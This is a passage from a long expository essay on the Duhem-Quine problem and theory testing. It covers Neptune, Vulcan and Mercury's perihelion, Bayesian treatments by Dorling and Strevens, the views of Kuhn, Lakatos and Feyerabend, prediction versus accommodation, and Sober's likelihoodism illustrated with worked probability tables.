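Grünbaum also offered a counterexample from the measurement of space. Einstein had argued that surveyors who use rods to find out whether a region obeys Euclid's geometry are testing geometry and physics together, because they must correct for influences such as heat, which stretches different materials by different amounts. Grünbaum replied that if rods of different materials agree everywhere in the region, there are no such distortions to correct. The surveyors can then test the geometry, and its defenders can't blame distorted rods for a result that contradicts it.

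Quine conceded much of this. In a 1962 letter to Grünbaum, he wrote that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". Duhem's argument still holds, since it requires only that we can't be sure which assumption is wrong, not that a hypothesis can always be saved by changing the others. In practice, a critic who accepts Quine's thesis can dismiss any failed prediction as inconclusive without looking into it, while one who accepts Duhem's has to say which assumption was wrong and what should replace it.

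History gives some support to the weaker claim. Norton (2021), in *The Uniqueness of Domain-Specific Inductive Logics*, argues that if evidence could never settle what a theory should contain, mature sciences would be full of incompatible rivals that fit the evidence equally well. Instead, one theory usually prevails and lasts. For instance, chemists do not choose between several incompatible lists of elements. But rivals may be missing because nobody has thought of them, and Norton's historical argument cannot rule this out by itself.

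### Uranus and Neptune

The discovery of Neptune shows how scientists can attribute a failed prediction to a false auxiliary assumption and then check whether they were right. In the early 1840s, Uranus was the most distant known planet, and it was not following the orbit astronomers had calculated for it. In Duhem's terms, H was Newton's theory of motion and gravity. The auxiliary assumptions, A, included the planets' masses and the assumptions that only gravity acted on the planets and that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus.

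An astronomer could have concluded from the irregularities in the motion of Uranus that Newton's law of gravity fails so far from the Sun. John Couch Adams in England and Urbain Le Verrier in France kept the law and gave up the assumption about the number of planets. Each worked backwards from the irregularities to the position of an unseen planet that would cause them. In September 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune, which Gillies puts 52 arcminutes from the predicted position, less than two widths of the full Moon.

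A rough calculation shows why this was such strong evidence. Suppose an undiscovered planet existed but had nothing to do with the irregularities. The planets all lie close to one great circle around the sky, which is 21,600 arcminutes long, so the chance that this planet would lie within 52 arcminutes of the predicted point, on either side, is 104 in 21,600, or about 1 in 200. The discovery was therefore a remarkable coincidence if the irregularities came from a failure of Newton's law.

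Le Verrier's calculation contained a false auxiliary assumption. He took the new planet's average distance from the Sun to be about 36 times the Earth's, but Neptune's is about 30 times. The error happened to make little difference to where astronomers should look that year.

Neptune was more than an excuse because anyone with a good telescope could look for it, without relying on the irregularities it was meant to explain. Popper's rule allows this kind of change, and Sober also asks for independent support for auxiliary assumptions. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as evidence that auxiliary hypotheses introduced to save a theory can lead to discoveries. They can also fail, as when Le Verrier tried the same approach on Mercury's orbit and predicted a planet that nobody could find.

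### Dividing the blame with Bayes' rule

Adams and Le Verrier had reasons to suspect one assumption more than another, but Duhem's schema leaves such reasons out. *Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2020) therefore separates the logical problem from an epistemic one, in which scientists have extra information that can justify suspecting a particular assumption. Scientists routinely solve epistemic problems of this kind, and Bayesians have tried to describe how by assigning a probability to each hypothesis about which assumptions are false.

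The standard example is the Moon, which appears to move slightly faster as the centuries pass. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained the whole effect with Newton's theory, and astronomers hailed the result as a triumph. In 1853 Adams, whose calculations had helped predict Neptune, reported that Laplace's explanation was "essentially incomplete". The correct calculation accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and instead gave up the assumption that the Earth rotates at a steady rate. If the tides slow the Earth's rotation, days get longer, and the Moon appears to speed up when astronomers measure time in days.

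It looks unfair that the same data should count as a triumph when they agreed with the theory and as a minor embarrassment when they did not. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reworked a calculation from 1979 to show that it was reasonable. Let H be Newton's theory and A the assumption that nothing changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling supposed that an astronomer of the time gave H a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. That leaves four combinations:

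| Combination | Probability before | Probability of the observed motion | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| H true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.897 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1,000 | 0.003 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.100 |

The first combination predicted something else, so the observation rules it out. If A is false, some unknown influence is at work, and Dorling estimated a 1 in 20 chance that it would produce an effect in the right direction and within about 10 percent of the right size. The third row, where Newton was wrong but the Earth's rotation was steady, matters most. In that case, a rival theory of gravity had to explain the Moon's motion. Dorling estimated that theories producing this kind of effect held only about one fiftieth of the total probability of all such rivals, and that they had a 1 in 20 chance of predicting the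 right size, which gives 1 in 1,000 overall.

Each value in the last column is the product of the second and third columns divided by the sum of these products, 0.02006. The probability of Newton's theory falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while the probability that the Earth's rotation is steady falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Newton's theory keeps most of its probability even when it starts with the lower value. Dorling showed this by exchanging the two starting values, giving Newton's theory 0.6 and the auxiliary assumption of steady rotation 0.9. The theory falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary assumption still drops to 0.067. This happens because nearly every serious rival to Newton's theory had the same trouble with the Moon. Most of them, like Newton's, implied no long-term speeding up, and those that did imply one tended to make it far too large. Abandoning Newton's theory would therefore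 not have helped astronomers explain what they saw.

### How the rivals' predictions move the blame

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a way to divide the blame without estimating what the rivals predict. He isolated the part of the observation's effect that comes purely from learning that H and A are not both true. If H and A are independent, the new probability of H is:

P(H | not both) = P(H) × [1 − P(A)] / [1 − P(H) × P(A)]

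With Dorling's starting values this is 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46, or about 0.78. The same formula with H and A exchanged gives 0.13 for A. The formula has the appealing consequence that whichever assumption starts out more probable stays more probable. It also needs only two numbers, and the astronomer had both before the prediction failed.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that Strevens's simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks. The formula gives the observation's full effect on H only if the observation is exactly as probable when H is false as when H is true and A is false. In Dorling's version of the Moon case, the observation's probability is about 0.02 when H is false and 0.05 when H is true and A is false, because few rivals could account for the effect. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a comparison of the two models, also concludes that Dorling's is preferable.

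The disagreement between the two results, 0.897 and 0.78, comes entirely from the rivals. To see this, keep Dorling's starting values and the chance of 1 in 20 when A is false, and change only how probable the rivals to H make the observation when A is true:

| Probability of the observation under the rivals | H after (0.9 before) | A after (0.6 before) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 (Dorling's estimate) | 0.90 | 0.003 |
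| 1/20 (same as when A is false) | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 1 (a rival predicted it exactly) | 0.23 | 0.75 |

The second row reproduces Strevens's figures. In the third, nearly all the blame falls on the theory, and the failed prediction makes the auxiliary assumption more probable. The theory, the auxiliary assumption and the failed prediction are the same in every row.

Dorling thought that theories in the social sciences are usually less protected from contrary evidence than theories in physics, because plausible rivals tend to predict that evidence. He gave the example of Marx's prediction that workers' living standards would fall over the long run under capitalism. Rival theories led people to expect the rise that occurred, so Marx's followers could not preserve much of the theory's probability by blaming an auxiliary assumption.

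A failed prediction can raise the probability of a theory if its rivals make the observed result even less likely. Dorling gives the example of an experiment in which Einstein and Wander de Haas tested whether magnetism comes from tiny circulating electric currents. The predicted effect appeared, but its size was wrong by a factor of two, and nobody could find a disturbance or a miscalculation to explain the difference. Physicists still took the result as strong support for the theory, because without such currents there was less than one chance in a thousand of seeing anything like it. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

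The results of these calculations depend on the probabilities chosen. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's case a "homework problem", in which the philosopher already knows which assumption scientists blamed and has to find probabilities that justify their choice. Exchanging the roles of H and A throughout, including what the alternatives to each predict, would shift the blame from the steady rotation to Newton's theory. Mayo also doubts that anyone can say how a nineteenth-century astronomer would have bet, or why all the alternatives to Newton, including those nobody had thought of, should get only a tenth of the probability.

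Dorling replies to the first worry that the inputs can't be chosen freely. His figure of one fiftieth rests on what the rival theories of gravity implied about the Moon, which historians can check, and his conclusion holds over a wide range of starting probabilities. This is a good answer for the Moon, where the rivals were few and well understood, but it is less persuasive where people disagree about which rivals are serious or what they predict.

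Mayo would have drawn a more cautious conclusion in 1853. Astronomers had only weak evidence that the Earth rotated steadily, so the Moon's motion gave them no good grounds for rejecting Newton's theory. But the Moon's motion also didn't show that the Earth's rotation was changing. To attribute the discrepancy to the tides, astronomers needed separate evidence that tides slow the Earth, just as they had needed to find Neptune before they could be confident that a planet was disturbing Uranus.

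## Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend: no rejection without a better theory

Popper and Duhem argued mainly from logic. In the 1960s several philosophers turned instead to the history of science and asked when scientists had given up their theories. Thomas Kuhn, an American physicist turned historian, answered in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists give up an established theory only when they have another to replace it.

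### Living with anomalies

Kuhn used the word "paradigm" for the theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. In most research, which he called normal science, scientists apply the paradigm to new puzzles. They treat an observation that doesn't fit as an anomaly, a puzzle they have not solved yet. If they fail to solve it, the failure is blamed on them rather than on the theory.

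This patience is often justified. For sixty years after Newton's original calculation, the predicted motion of the Moon's perigee, the point in its orbit closest to the Earth, was only half of what astronomers observed. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but hardly anyone took them seriously. In 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics. If astronomers had followed a strict rule of refutation, they would have abandoned a successful theory because of a calculation error.

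Kuhn argued that every theory always faces some anomalies. If any misfit were enough to reject a theory, scientists would have to reject every theory. Rejecting theories only for severe misfits would require a way to measure severity, and Kuhn doubted Popper's followers could find one. He thought it made more sense to ask which of two theories fits the facts better. Neither Joseph Priestley's theory of combustion nor Antoine Lavoisier's agreed exactly with the observations, but within about a decade most chemists had concluded that Lavoisier's fitted better.

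A rival theory doesn't settle the matter by itself, however, because supporters of competing paradigms may disagree about what a theory has to explain. Many of Newton's critics wanted to know what causes gravity, while his followers were content to describe its effects. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a conversion, though he thought good arguments could help bring one about.

Kuhn noticed that his claim applied to his own argument against Popper. His historical cases were anomalies for Popper's philosophy, and he expected its defenders to adjust it to fit them. By his own reasoning, the cases could overturn that philosophy only together with a rival account of science.

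### Lakatos's conditions for a better theory

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, accepted much of Kuhn's history but wanted to show that changes of theory can be rational. He set out his view in a long essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 collection he edited with Alan Musgrave.

Lakatos imagined a physicist, before Einstein, who finds that a small planet is straying from the path Newton's theory predicts. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. Astronomers build a bigger telescope and find nothing, so the physicist suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the unseen planet. A satellite finds no cloud, and the physicist suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. If the planet, the cloud or the field had turned up, everyone would have hailed it as a victory for Newton. But failing to find them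 doesn't force the physicist to give up Newton's theory, because there could always be some further influence nobody has thought of.

Lakatos concluded that a theory T is falsified only when someone has proposed another theory, T′, that meets three conditions:

1. T′ predicts new facts, which T made improbable or ruled out.
2. T′ explains everything that T had successfully explained.
3. Observations have confirmed some of the new predictions.

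Lakatos wrote that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory." Popper had remarked that scientists usually have another hypothesis ready before they refute the first, and Lakatos replied that they must have one.

The first and third conditions together require a high likelihood ratio, because scientists must have observed something that is probable under T′ and improbable under T. The second prevents T′ from replacing T through one lucky prediction while failing to explain what T already could. T′ can have anomalies of its own, and Lakatos thought new theories usually inherit some from the old ones.

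Lakatos applied the word "scientific" to a series of theories rather than to a single one. He called such a series a research programme. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes it, the programme has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters keep and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. Otherwise it is degenerating. The adjustment that led to Neptune was progressive. If the bridge survives and Engineer C responds that it fails at 50 tonnes unless something holds it up, C's programme is degenerating.

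These definitions allow scientists to say which of two programmes is ahead, but not when to abandon the other. Lakatos accepted that it may take indefinitely long to find out whether a new prediction is true, so supporters of a degenerating programme can always hope it will recover.

### Mercury and Vulcan

Mercury's perihelion, the point of its orbit closest to the Sun, moves slowly around the Sun, mainly because other planets pull on Mercury. According to a book review on the website Fourmilab, Newton's theory predicted 526.7 arcseconds of movement a century, but nineteenth-century astronomers measured 565, which left about 38 unexplained. Later measurements raised the discrepancy to 43. At that rate the unexplained movement would take three million years to complete a circle, but it was much larger than the errors of observation.

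Le Verrier tried the method that had worked for Neptune. Sheehan and Misch write that he proposed an unknown planet, or a ring of debris, inside Mercury's orbit. A French country doctor reported seeing the planet in 1859, and Le Verrier endorsed the sighting. According to National Geographic (2015), The New York Times hailed it as one of the great discoveries of the century. *The anomaly hunters*, an article in Prospect magazine, recounts that astronomers named the planet Vulcan and that people occasionally claimed to have seen it over the next fifty years, although no such planet exists.

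By Lakatos's standards, the Vulcan hypothesis began well because it predicted something new that astronomers could look for, but they never confirmed it. Even so, Kuhn notes that nobody seriously questioned Newton's theory because of Mercury.

Einstein had been interested in the problem since at least 1907, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *The Einstein-Besso Manuscript on the Motion of the Perihelion of Mercury*. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated what an early version of his theory of gravity implied for Mercury. Janssen and Renn (2021) report that it accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds. Einstein too kept working on his theory despite the anomaly, for two more years. He replaced it with general relativity in 1915, and on 18 November he presented a calculation that gave the full 43 (Weinstein, 2022, *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously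 known evidence*).

Astronomers had known for decades that Newton's theory and their list of the bodies near the Sun could not both be right. After 1915, general relativity gave them a good reason to blame Newton's theory. Suppose that, under Newton's theory, unseen matter could have caused any extra movement from 0 to 100 arcseconds with equal probability, and that astronomers could measure the movement to within 1 arcsecond either way. A measurement that agreed with 43 arcseconds then had a probability of about 0.02 under Newton's theory and close to 1 under general relativity, so it favoured general relativity by about 50 to 1. The failed searches for Vulcan raised the ratio further.

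In 1914 the measurement was just as improbable under Newton's theory. But the only alternative was the vague idea that Newton's law was wrong in some way, which did not make 43 any more probable than 20 or 70. The measurement could not count heavily against Newton's theory until another theory implied that specific figure.

Paul Feyerabend pointed out in *Against Method* (1993) that the 43 arcseconds are what remains after classical mechanics has accounted for the rest of the movement, so physicists derive the figure from a mixture of relativity and classical physics. Duhem's point that assumptions are tested in groups therefore applies to Einstein's success as well as to Newton's failure.

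### Brownian motion and the second law

Kuhn and Lakatos thought that scientists need a rival theory before they can treat an anomaly as a refutation. Feyerabend argued in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (1962) that they sometimes need one even to establish the fact that would refute a theory.

His example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of microscopic grains in a liquid. The second law of thermodynamics, in its original form, rules out a machine that keeps running just by drawing heat from surroundings at a single temperature. A jiggling grain is such a machine, because the liquid resists its movement and the energy that keeps it moving comes from the liquid's heat.

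To prove this directly, an experimenter would have had to follow the grain's exact path, calculate its energy and the work it did against the liquid, and show that the liquid lost a matching amount of heat. Feyerabend said nobody could make such measurements.

Physicists refuted the law in another way. In the kinetic theory, heat is the random motion of molecules, and a grain moves because molecules strike it unevenly. In 1905 Einstein used this theory to calculate how far a grain should drift on average in a given time. For a grain a thousandth of a millimetre across, in water at room temperature, his formula gives about seven thousandths of a millimetre in one minute, and twice that in four minutes. An experimenter can check this with a microscope and a clock, without measuring any heat. Jean Perrin confirmed the predictions between 1908 and 1911. Physicists then kept the second law for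 large systems, where such fluctuations are negligible.

Feyerabend concluded that scientists should develop several theories that agree with the known facts but conflict with each other elsewhere, even when the accepted theory is not in trouble. Kuhn thought this was usually wasteful, like retooling a factory before it is necessary.

Ronald Laymon raised the main historical objection in 1977, and *Einstein, Entropy and Anomalies*, by Sirtes and Oberheim, describes the exchange that followed. Laymon pointed out that the French physicist Louis Georges Gouy had studied Brownian motion experimentally in 1888, 17 years before Einstein's calculation. Gouy excluded one external cause after another and concluded that the motion contradicted the second law of thermodynamics. If Gouy's argument was sound, physicists did not need the rival theory to discover the conflict.

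S. G. Couvalis defended Feyerabend in *Feyerabend and Laymon on Brownian Motion* (1988), arguing that nobody had refuted the second law before Perrin's work, or could have without confirming a rival's predictions. Gouy could not rule out an undiscovered energy source, and physicists did not discover X-rays until 1895. Sirtes and Oberheim add that Gouy already believed in atoms and that his experiments did not persuade physicists who didn't. Henri Poincaré discussed Gouy's results in a 1904 lecture and said that nothing yet proved the old principles would fail.

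Gouy's belief in atoms may explain why he drew his conclusion, but it does not make his experiments weaker evidence. The possibility of an unknown energy source is a better reply, and it was a reasonable worry in 1888. After Perrin's measurements, however, such a source would also have had to move the grains by the distances Einstein had calculated. So the rival theory made the evidence against the second law much stronger, but Gouy already had some. This supports Feyerabend's advice to develop rivals early more than it supports his claim that the refutation was impossible without one.

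### Rejecting a theory with no successor

Kuhn, Lakatos and Feyerabend were partly describing what scientists do and partly recommending it. Feyerabend insisted most strongly that a method is a set of rules, and that scientists may be wrong to break them even if they all do. Lakatos gave more weight to history and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains, counted it against a theory of rationality if the theory made much of the history of science look irrational. He thought simple versions of Popper's view did this.

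As a description of what scientists do, the claim that they never reject a theory without a replacement has exceptions. Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, gives the example of the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. The Scottish scientist David Brewster thought that gases in the Sun's atmosphere absorbed the missing light. James Forbes reasoned that light from the edge of the Sun crosses more of that atmosphere, so its spectrum should have more and broader lines. He looked during an eclipse in 1836 and found no difference. Brewster repeated the work and agreed that his explanation had failed, although nobody had a better one.

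Kuhn could reply that this was only a hypothesis within a paradigm. Kline therefore also cites James Clerk Maxwell, who found that the kinetic theory gave the wrong values for the heat needed to warm certain gases. Maxwell tried increasingly complicated models of molecules, then argued that no internal mechanism could solve the problem. He concluded that the theory was beyond repair, though he had no idea what should replace it.

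Both cases show that scientists can reject a theory before they have a replacement, but both rejections were mistaken. Gustav Kirchhoff's 1859 explanation of the dark lines was again that gases around the Sun absorb the light. Maxwell was right that at least one of his assumptions was false, but he misidentified which. Physicists eventually traced his problem to classical mechanics, which quantum theory replaced. They kept the idea that heat is the motion of molecules, and Einstein relied on it in 1905.

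Kline argues more generally that Duhem ruled out only conclusive refutation, which rejecting a theory doesn't require. For example, under Strevens's formula, if a theory starts with a probability of 0.9 and its auxiliary assumptions with 0.999, a failed prediction reduces the theory's probability to less than 0.01. The calculation doesn't include a specific successor, though it relies on Strevens's simplifying assumption about the rivals.

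Kline also distinguishes between believing that a theory is false and ceasing to use it. Physicists believe that classical mechanics is false, but they use it more often than the theories that replaced it. Kuhn's claim is much more plausible when applied to use, because a scientist who stops using one theory needs another to work with. So scientists can have good reason to believe that a theory is false before they have a successor, provided they have checked the auxiliary assumptions well enough. They had not done this for Newton's theory before 1915, because they could not be sure that they knew of everything near the Sun.

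### Prediction and accommodation

Lakatos's third condition gives special weight to successful predictions, and Kuhn agreed that they are unusually persuasive. One of Kuhn's examples was Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson, who opposed the theory, showed that it implied something seemingly absurd, a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disk. Fresnel then demonstrated the spot, and French resistance to his theory soon collapsed.

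Many scientists think that a success like this counts for more than accommodation, in which a theorist designs a theory to fit known facts. Giere, in *Testing Theoretical Hypotheses*, traces the idea back at least to the sixteenth century. In the nineteenth, William Whewell argued that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result must be true, and John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the uninformed. Bayes' rule seems to favour Mill, because the probability of an observation under a hypothesis is the same whether people made the observation before or after they thought of the hypothesis.

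The philosopher Patrick Maher defended the value of prediction with a thought experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on prediction. One person watches 99 coin tosses that show no pattern, then lists the results and adds that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person announces the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 prove correct. Both have put forward the same hypothesis, and it fits the same evidence, but we would trust the second person far more about the last toss.

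The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. Someone who had put the odds at a billion to one against the second person having a reliable method should now be almost certain that they have one. The first person has given no such evidence. Prediction matters here because it is evidence about how the predictor arrived at the hypothesis.

Marc Lange showed that this depends heavily on the example. If the 99 tosses alternate strictly between tails and heads, the second person has little or no advantage, because anyone can see the pattern. John Maynard Keynes had suggested a similar explanation in 1921, that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons, not the timing, make it more credible.

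The worry about accommodation is that a theorist can adjust a theory to fit almost anything. Critics of AI pessimists make the same complaint, saying that they explain evidence only afterwards. An astronomer could have accounted for Mercury's 43 arcseconds by supposing that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would fit very well, but only because the astronomer chose the exponent to match the discrepancy, and a different exponent would have fitted 20 arcseconds just as well.

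But a hypothesis can be built from the data and still have strong support. Mayo gives the example of a teacher who calculates the average of a class's test scores. The hypothesis that this is the class average comes entirely from the scores, yet it could hardly fit them if it were false.

John Worrall's account explains the difference between the two cases. When scientists use data to set an adjustable quantity in a theory, the data support that version of the theory only if there is separate evidence for the theory in general. The astronomer can work out from Mercury's orbit what the exponent must be if gravity follows a law of this form, but not that gravity does follow one. Once the exponent is fixed, however, the new law implies that every planet's perihelion advances by the same extra angle on each orbit. If Venus and the Earth showed this advance, it would be real evidence for the law,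 even if astronomers had recorded the movements a century earlier.

By this standard, Mercury was strong evidence for general relativity, even though Einstein already knew about the decades-old discrepancy. His theory had no exponent to adjust. He had tried an earlier theory on Mercury, but he had not tried so many that one was likely to fit by chance.

Musgrave proposed that a consequence of a theory counts as a new prediction if the best existing rival does not also imply it. The 43 arcseconds were a new prediction in this sense because Newton's theory, with the bodies astronomers knew about, did not imply them. If astronomers had found Vulcan, and it had been heavy enough, Einstein's calculation would have given the same answer but would have provided little reason to prefer his theory to Newton's.

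## Sober and the likelihoodists: every test is a comparison

Kuhn and Lakatos argued from history that scientists need a rival theory before they can reject the one they have. Elliott Sober reached a related conclusion from probability. He has argued since 1990 that if a hypothesis makes an observation neither certain nor impossible, the observation can count for or against that hypothesis only in comparison with a rival hypothesis.

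### The law of likelihood

Sober starts from a principle that the philosopher Ian Hacking called the law of likelihood in 1965. The geneticist Anthony Edwards and the statistician Richard Royall defended it in books published in 1972 and 1997. An observation E favours H1 over H2 if and only if

P(E|H1) > P(E|H2)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favors one hypothesis over another. Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the prior odds, but likelihoodists use it without them. Royall distinguished three questions: how the evidence bears on the hypotheses, what to believe, and what to do. The law of likelihood applies only to the first.

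The likelihood ratio is useful because strongly misleading evidence is rare. Suppose H2 is true, and consider all the observations that would favour H1 by at least 20 to 1, meaning that each is at least 20 times as probable under H1 as under H2. Their probabilities under H1 cannot add up to more than 1, so under H2 they cannot add up to more than 1/20.

The bound holds only if someone names H1 before seeing the evidence. Suppose you draw the seven of hearts from a shuffled deck. The draw would be certain if all 52 cards were the seven of hearts, so it favours that hypothesis over a normal deck by 52 to 1. With a normal deck, you would get this misleading result in only one draw out of 52 if you had named the hypothesis in advance, but in every draw if you made up the hypothesis to match the card.

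Likelihoodists accept the figure of 52 to 1 but reply that trick decks are so rare that you should still believe yours is normal, just as a noise in the attic shouldn't make you believe in gremlins. This reply works for cards, because we know roughly how common trick decks are. It works less well for scientific theories, because likelihoodists usually doubt that anyone can say how probable a theory was before the evidence came in.

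### Why there is no probabilistic modus tollens

The law by itself does not rule out evidence against a single hypothesis, as Sober, in *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, acknowledges. To rule that out, he needs a second argument, about what happens to Popper's modus tollens when predictions are only probable. The obvious adaptation is:

If H is true, E is very improbable. E happened. Therefore, H is probably false.

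Modus tollens is invalid when adapted to probabilities. If a hypothesis makes an observation very improbable, and you observe it anyway, it doesn't follow that the hypothesis is probably false. A normal deck gives the seven of hearts a probability of 1 in 52, but drawing that card is no reason to think that the deck is probably abnormal. The inference looks reasonable partly because modus ponens does adapt in this way. If Y is very probable given X, and X is all you have learned, you should think Y very probable.

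Lowering the cutoff below 1 in 52 doesn't help. Sober imagines 3,800 spins of a roulette wheel, with a theory that gives double zero a probability of 1/38 on each spin. Double zero comes up 100 times, exactly the expected number, yet the theory gives that exact sequence of results a probability of about 10⁻²⁰¹. The same problem affects any theory that makes many predictions with less than certainty. If a theory gives each of 100 independent events a probability of 0.95 and all 100 happen, it has done very well, but the probability it gave to all of them happening was only about 0.006.

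People have nevertheless proposed cut-offs. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested rejecting any theory that makes the probability of life starting on Earth less than 1 in 100 billion billion, roughly the number of planets in the universe. Sober objects that this assumes, without evidence, that the Earth was at least as favourable to life as the average suitable planet. William Dembski, a defender of intelligent design, put the limit for events without an intelligent cause at 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Brigandt, in *Critical Notice*, a review of Sober's 2008 book, explains that lowering this limit would not help, because no probability is small enough without a comparison.

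The probability of the roulette sequence is well below Dembski's limit. Dembski would not attribute the sequence to design, because he also required the event to fit a pattern that someone could specify independently. But the natural reason to choose one pattern over another is that a rival hypothesis makes that pattern more probable, as when Popper chose the proportion of heads.

Sober rejects the more cautious principle that an improbable observation at least counts against the hypothesis, even if it leaves the hypothesis probable. He uses an example from Royall. A valet brings you an urn, and you want to test the hypothesis that 2 percent of its balls are white. You draw a white ball, which is improbable if the hypothesis is true. But suppose you own only two urns, and in the other one just 0.0001 percent of the balls are white. Then the white ball favours the 2 percent hypothesis over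 the alternative by 20,000 to 1.

### The same result against different rivals

Sober concludes that evidence relates an observation to two hypotheses, although people usually mention only one. Suppose a coin lands heads 496 times in 1,000 tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly 496 heads is about 0.024. That is low, but even 500 heads, the most probable result, has a probability of only 0.025. The table compares the fair coin with four others.

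| Probability of heads on each toss | Probability of 496 heads in 1,000 | Likelihood ratio for the fair coin against this one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.496 | 0.025 | 0.97 |
| 0.51 | 0.017 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 3.7 billion |
| 0.9 | about 10⁻²²⁷ | more than 10²²⁵ |

So the result overwhelmingly favours a fair coin over one that lands heads 90 percent of the time. It barely distinguishes a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 percent of the time, and it very slightly favours a coin with a 49.6 percent probability of heads over a fair one.

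The table has no row for "the coin is biased" because that hypothesis does not specify how biased the coin is, and so gives 496 heads no definite probability. Sober thinks the negation of a scientific theory has the same problem, which is one of his reasons for not being a Bayesian about such theories.

Many people would say that 496 heads fits a fair coin well, without thinking of any other coin. Ronald Fisher's significance tests make this idea precise by using the probability of a result at least as far from 500 as the one observed, which here is about 0.82. Sober regards these tests as another form of the invalid modus tollens, since researchers who use them reject a hypothesis when that probability is low enough.

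### Odd, even and a deceiving demon

Two hypotheses can be just as hard to tell apart when neither mentions probability. Sober's example is the claim that page 38 of a book has an odd number of letters. Counting the letters tests this against the claim that the number is even. But another rival is that the number is even and a demon makes everyone who counts the letters get an odd number. Both hypotheses predict an odd count, so recounting can't distinguish them.

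The demon would be a strange reason to call the claim about page 38 untestable, but it would be wrong to call the claim testable against every rival. Sober therefore held that a complete statement about testability has to name both the hypothesis and its rival.

Sober used this idea to take a position between realism and empiricism, which he called contrastive empiricism. Realists think scientists can learn about unobservable things such as electrons, while empiricists think evidence can justify only claims about what people can observe. For Sober, the important question is whether rival hypotheses predict different observations. A physicist can test one hypothesis about electrons against another that predicts different instrument readings, but nobody can test the claim that there is a printed page in front of them against the hypothesis that a demon is producing exactly the same experience.

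### Refutation without a rival

Sober makes an exception for deduction. He accepts Popper's modus tollens, even when the prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, provided we know those assumptions are true. His thesis covers only hypotheses that give observations a probability between zero and one.

Sober thinks the exception covers little of science, because hypotheses rarely imply observations on their own. Once a scientist allows for measurement error, even a prediction that was certain in theory becomes only probable. Einstein's theory implied that starlight would bend by exactly 1.75 arcseconds, but the astronomers of 1919 could predict only a range of probable measurements from it.

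By Sober's standard, then, the measurement of 1.98 ± 0.18 arcseconds from the 4-inch telescope at Sobral counted against the Newtonian value of 0.87 only in comparison with a rival value. If the measurement's errors followed a bell curve, it favoured Einstein's value over the Newtonian one by about 80 million to 1. But a rival would have been easy to find even before Einstein, because every other amount of bending is one. On the same assumption about errors, the measurement favours a deflection of 1.9 arcseconds, which no theory predicted, over 0.87 by over 100 million to 1.

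Sober's disagreement with Popper is less serious when a hypothesis gives a value for some measurable quantity. The other possible values are then its rivals, and we can compare it with them without a theory that explains any of them. So Sober's view does not support Lakatos's stronger claim that a theory stands until a better theory replaces it. The disagreement with Popper is more serious for hypotheses about complicated matters, such as how life began, where it is hard to construct a rival that gives the evidence any definite probability.

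### Independent support for auxiliary assumptions

Likelihoods usually depend on auxiliary assumptions, so Sober also needs a rule about which assumptions a tester may use. He illustrates it with a pregnancy test. Suppose a kit gives a positive result for 99 percent of pregnant women and 1 percent of women who are not pregnant. A positive result then favours pregnancy by 99 to 1. But if the manufacturer has swapped the labels, the same result favours the opposite conclusion by the same ratio, so the doctor has to know whether the labels are correct.

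Sober requires that a tester's reasons for accepting an auxiliary assumption be independent of both the hypotheses under test and the observation used to test them. For example, she can't find out whether a pregnancy kit is reliable by assuming that the woman being tested is pregnant and noticing that the kit gives a positive result.

The second part of this requirement blocks a logical trick. If the kit has given a positive result, the statement "Either there are no undetectable angels or the result is positive" is true because its second half is true. Together with "There are undetectable angels", it implies the positive result. If testers could use such statements, every hypothesis would predict everything already observed.

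Sober's *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* (2004) shows what independent support might look like. A company in Madison tries its tuberculosis kit on 1,000 people known to have the disease and 1,000 known not to have it. A company in Middleton does the same. Later, a patient, Newman, tests positive, but nobody knows which company made the kit. The table gives the probability of the positive result in each case.

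| | Madison kit | Middleton kit |
|---|---|---|
| Newman has tuberculosis | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Newman does not have tuberculosis | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The result favours tuberculosis by about 500 to 1 if the kit came from Madison and by about 200 to 1 if it came from Middleton, so it is strong evidence that Newman has the disease whichever kit was used. It is very poor evidence about where the kit came from, because it favours Madison by 1.007 to 1 if Newman has the disease and Middleton by 2.5 to 1 if he doesn't. Without some idea of whether he has it, we cannot say which kit the result favours.

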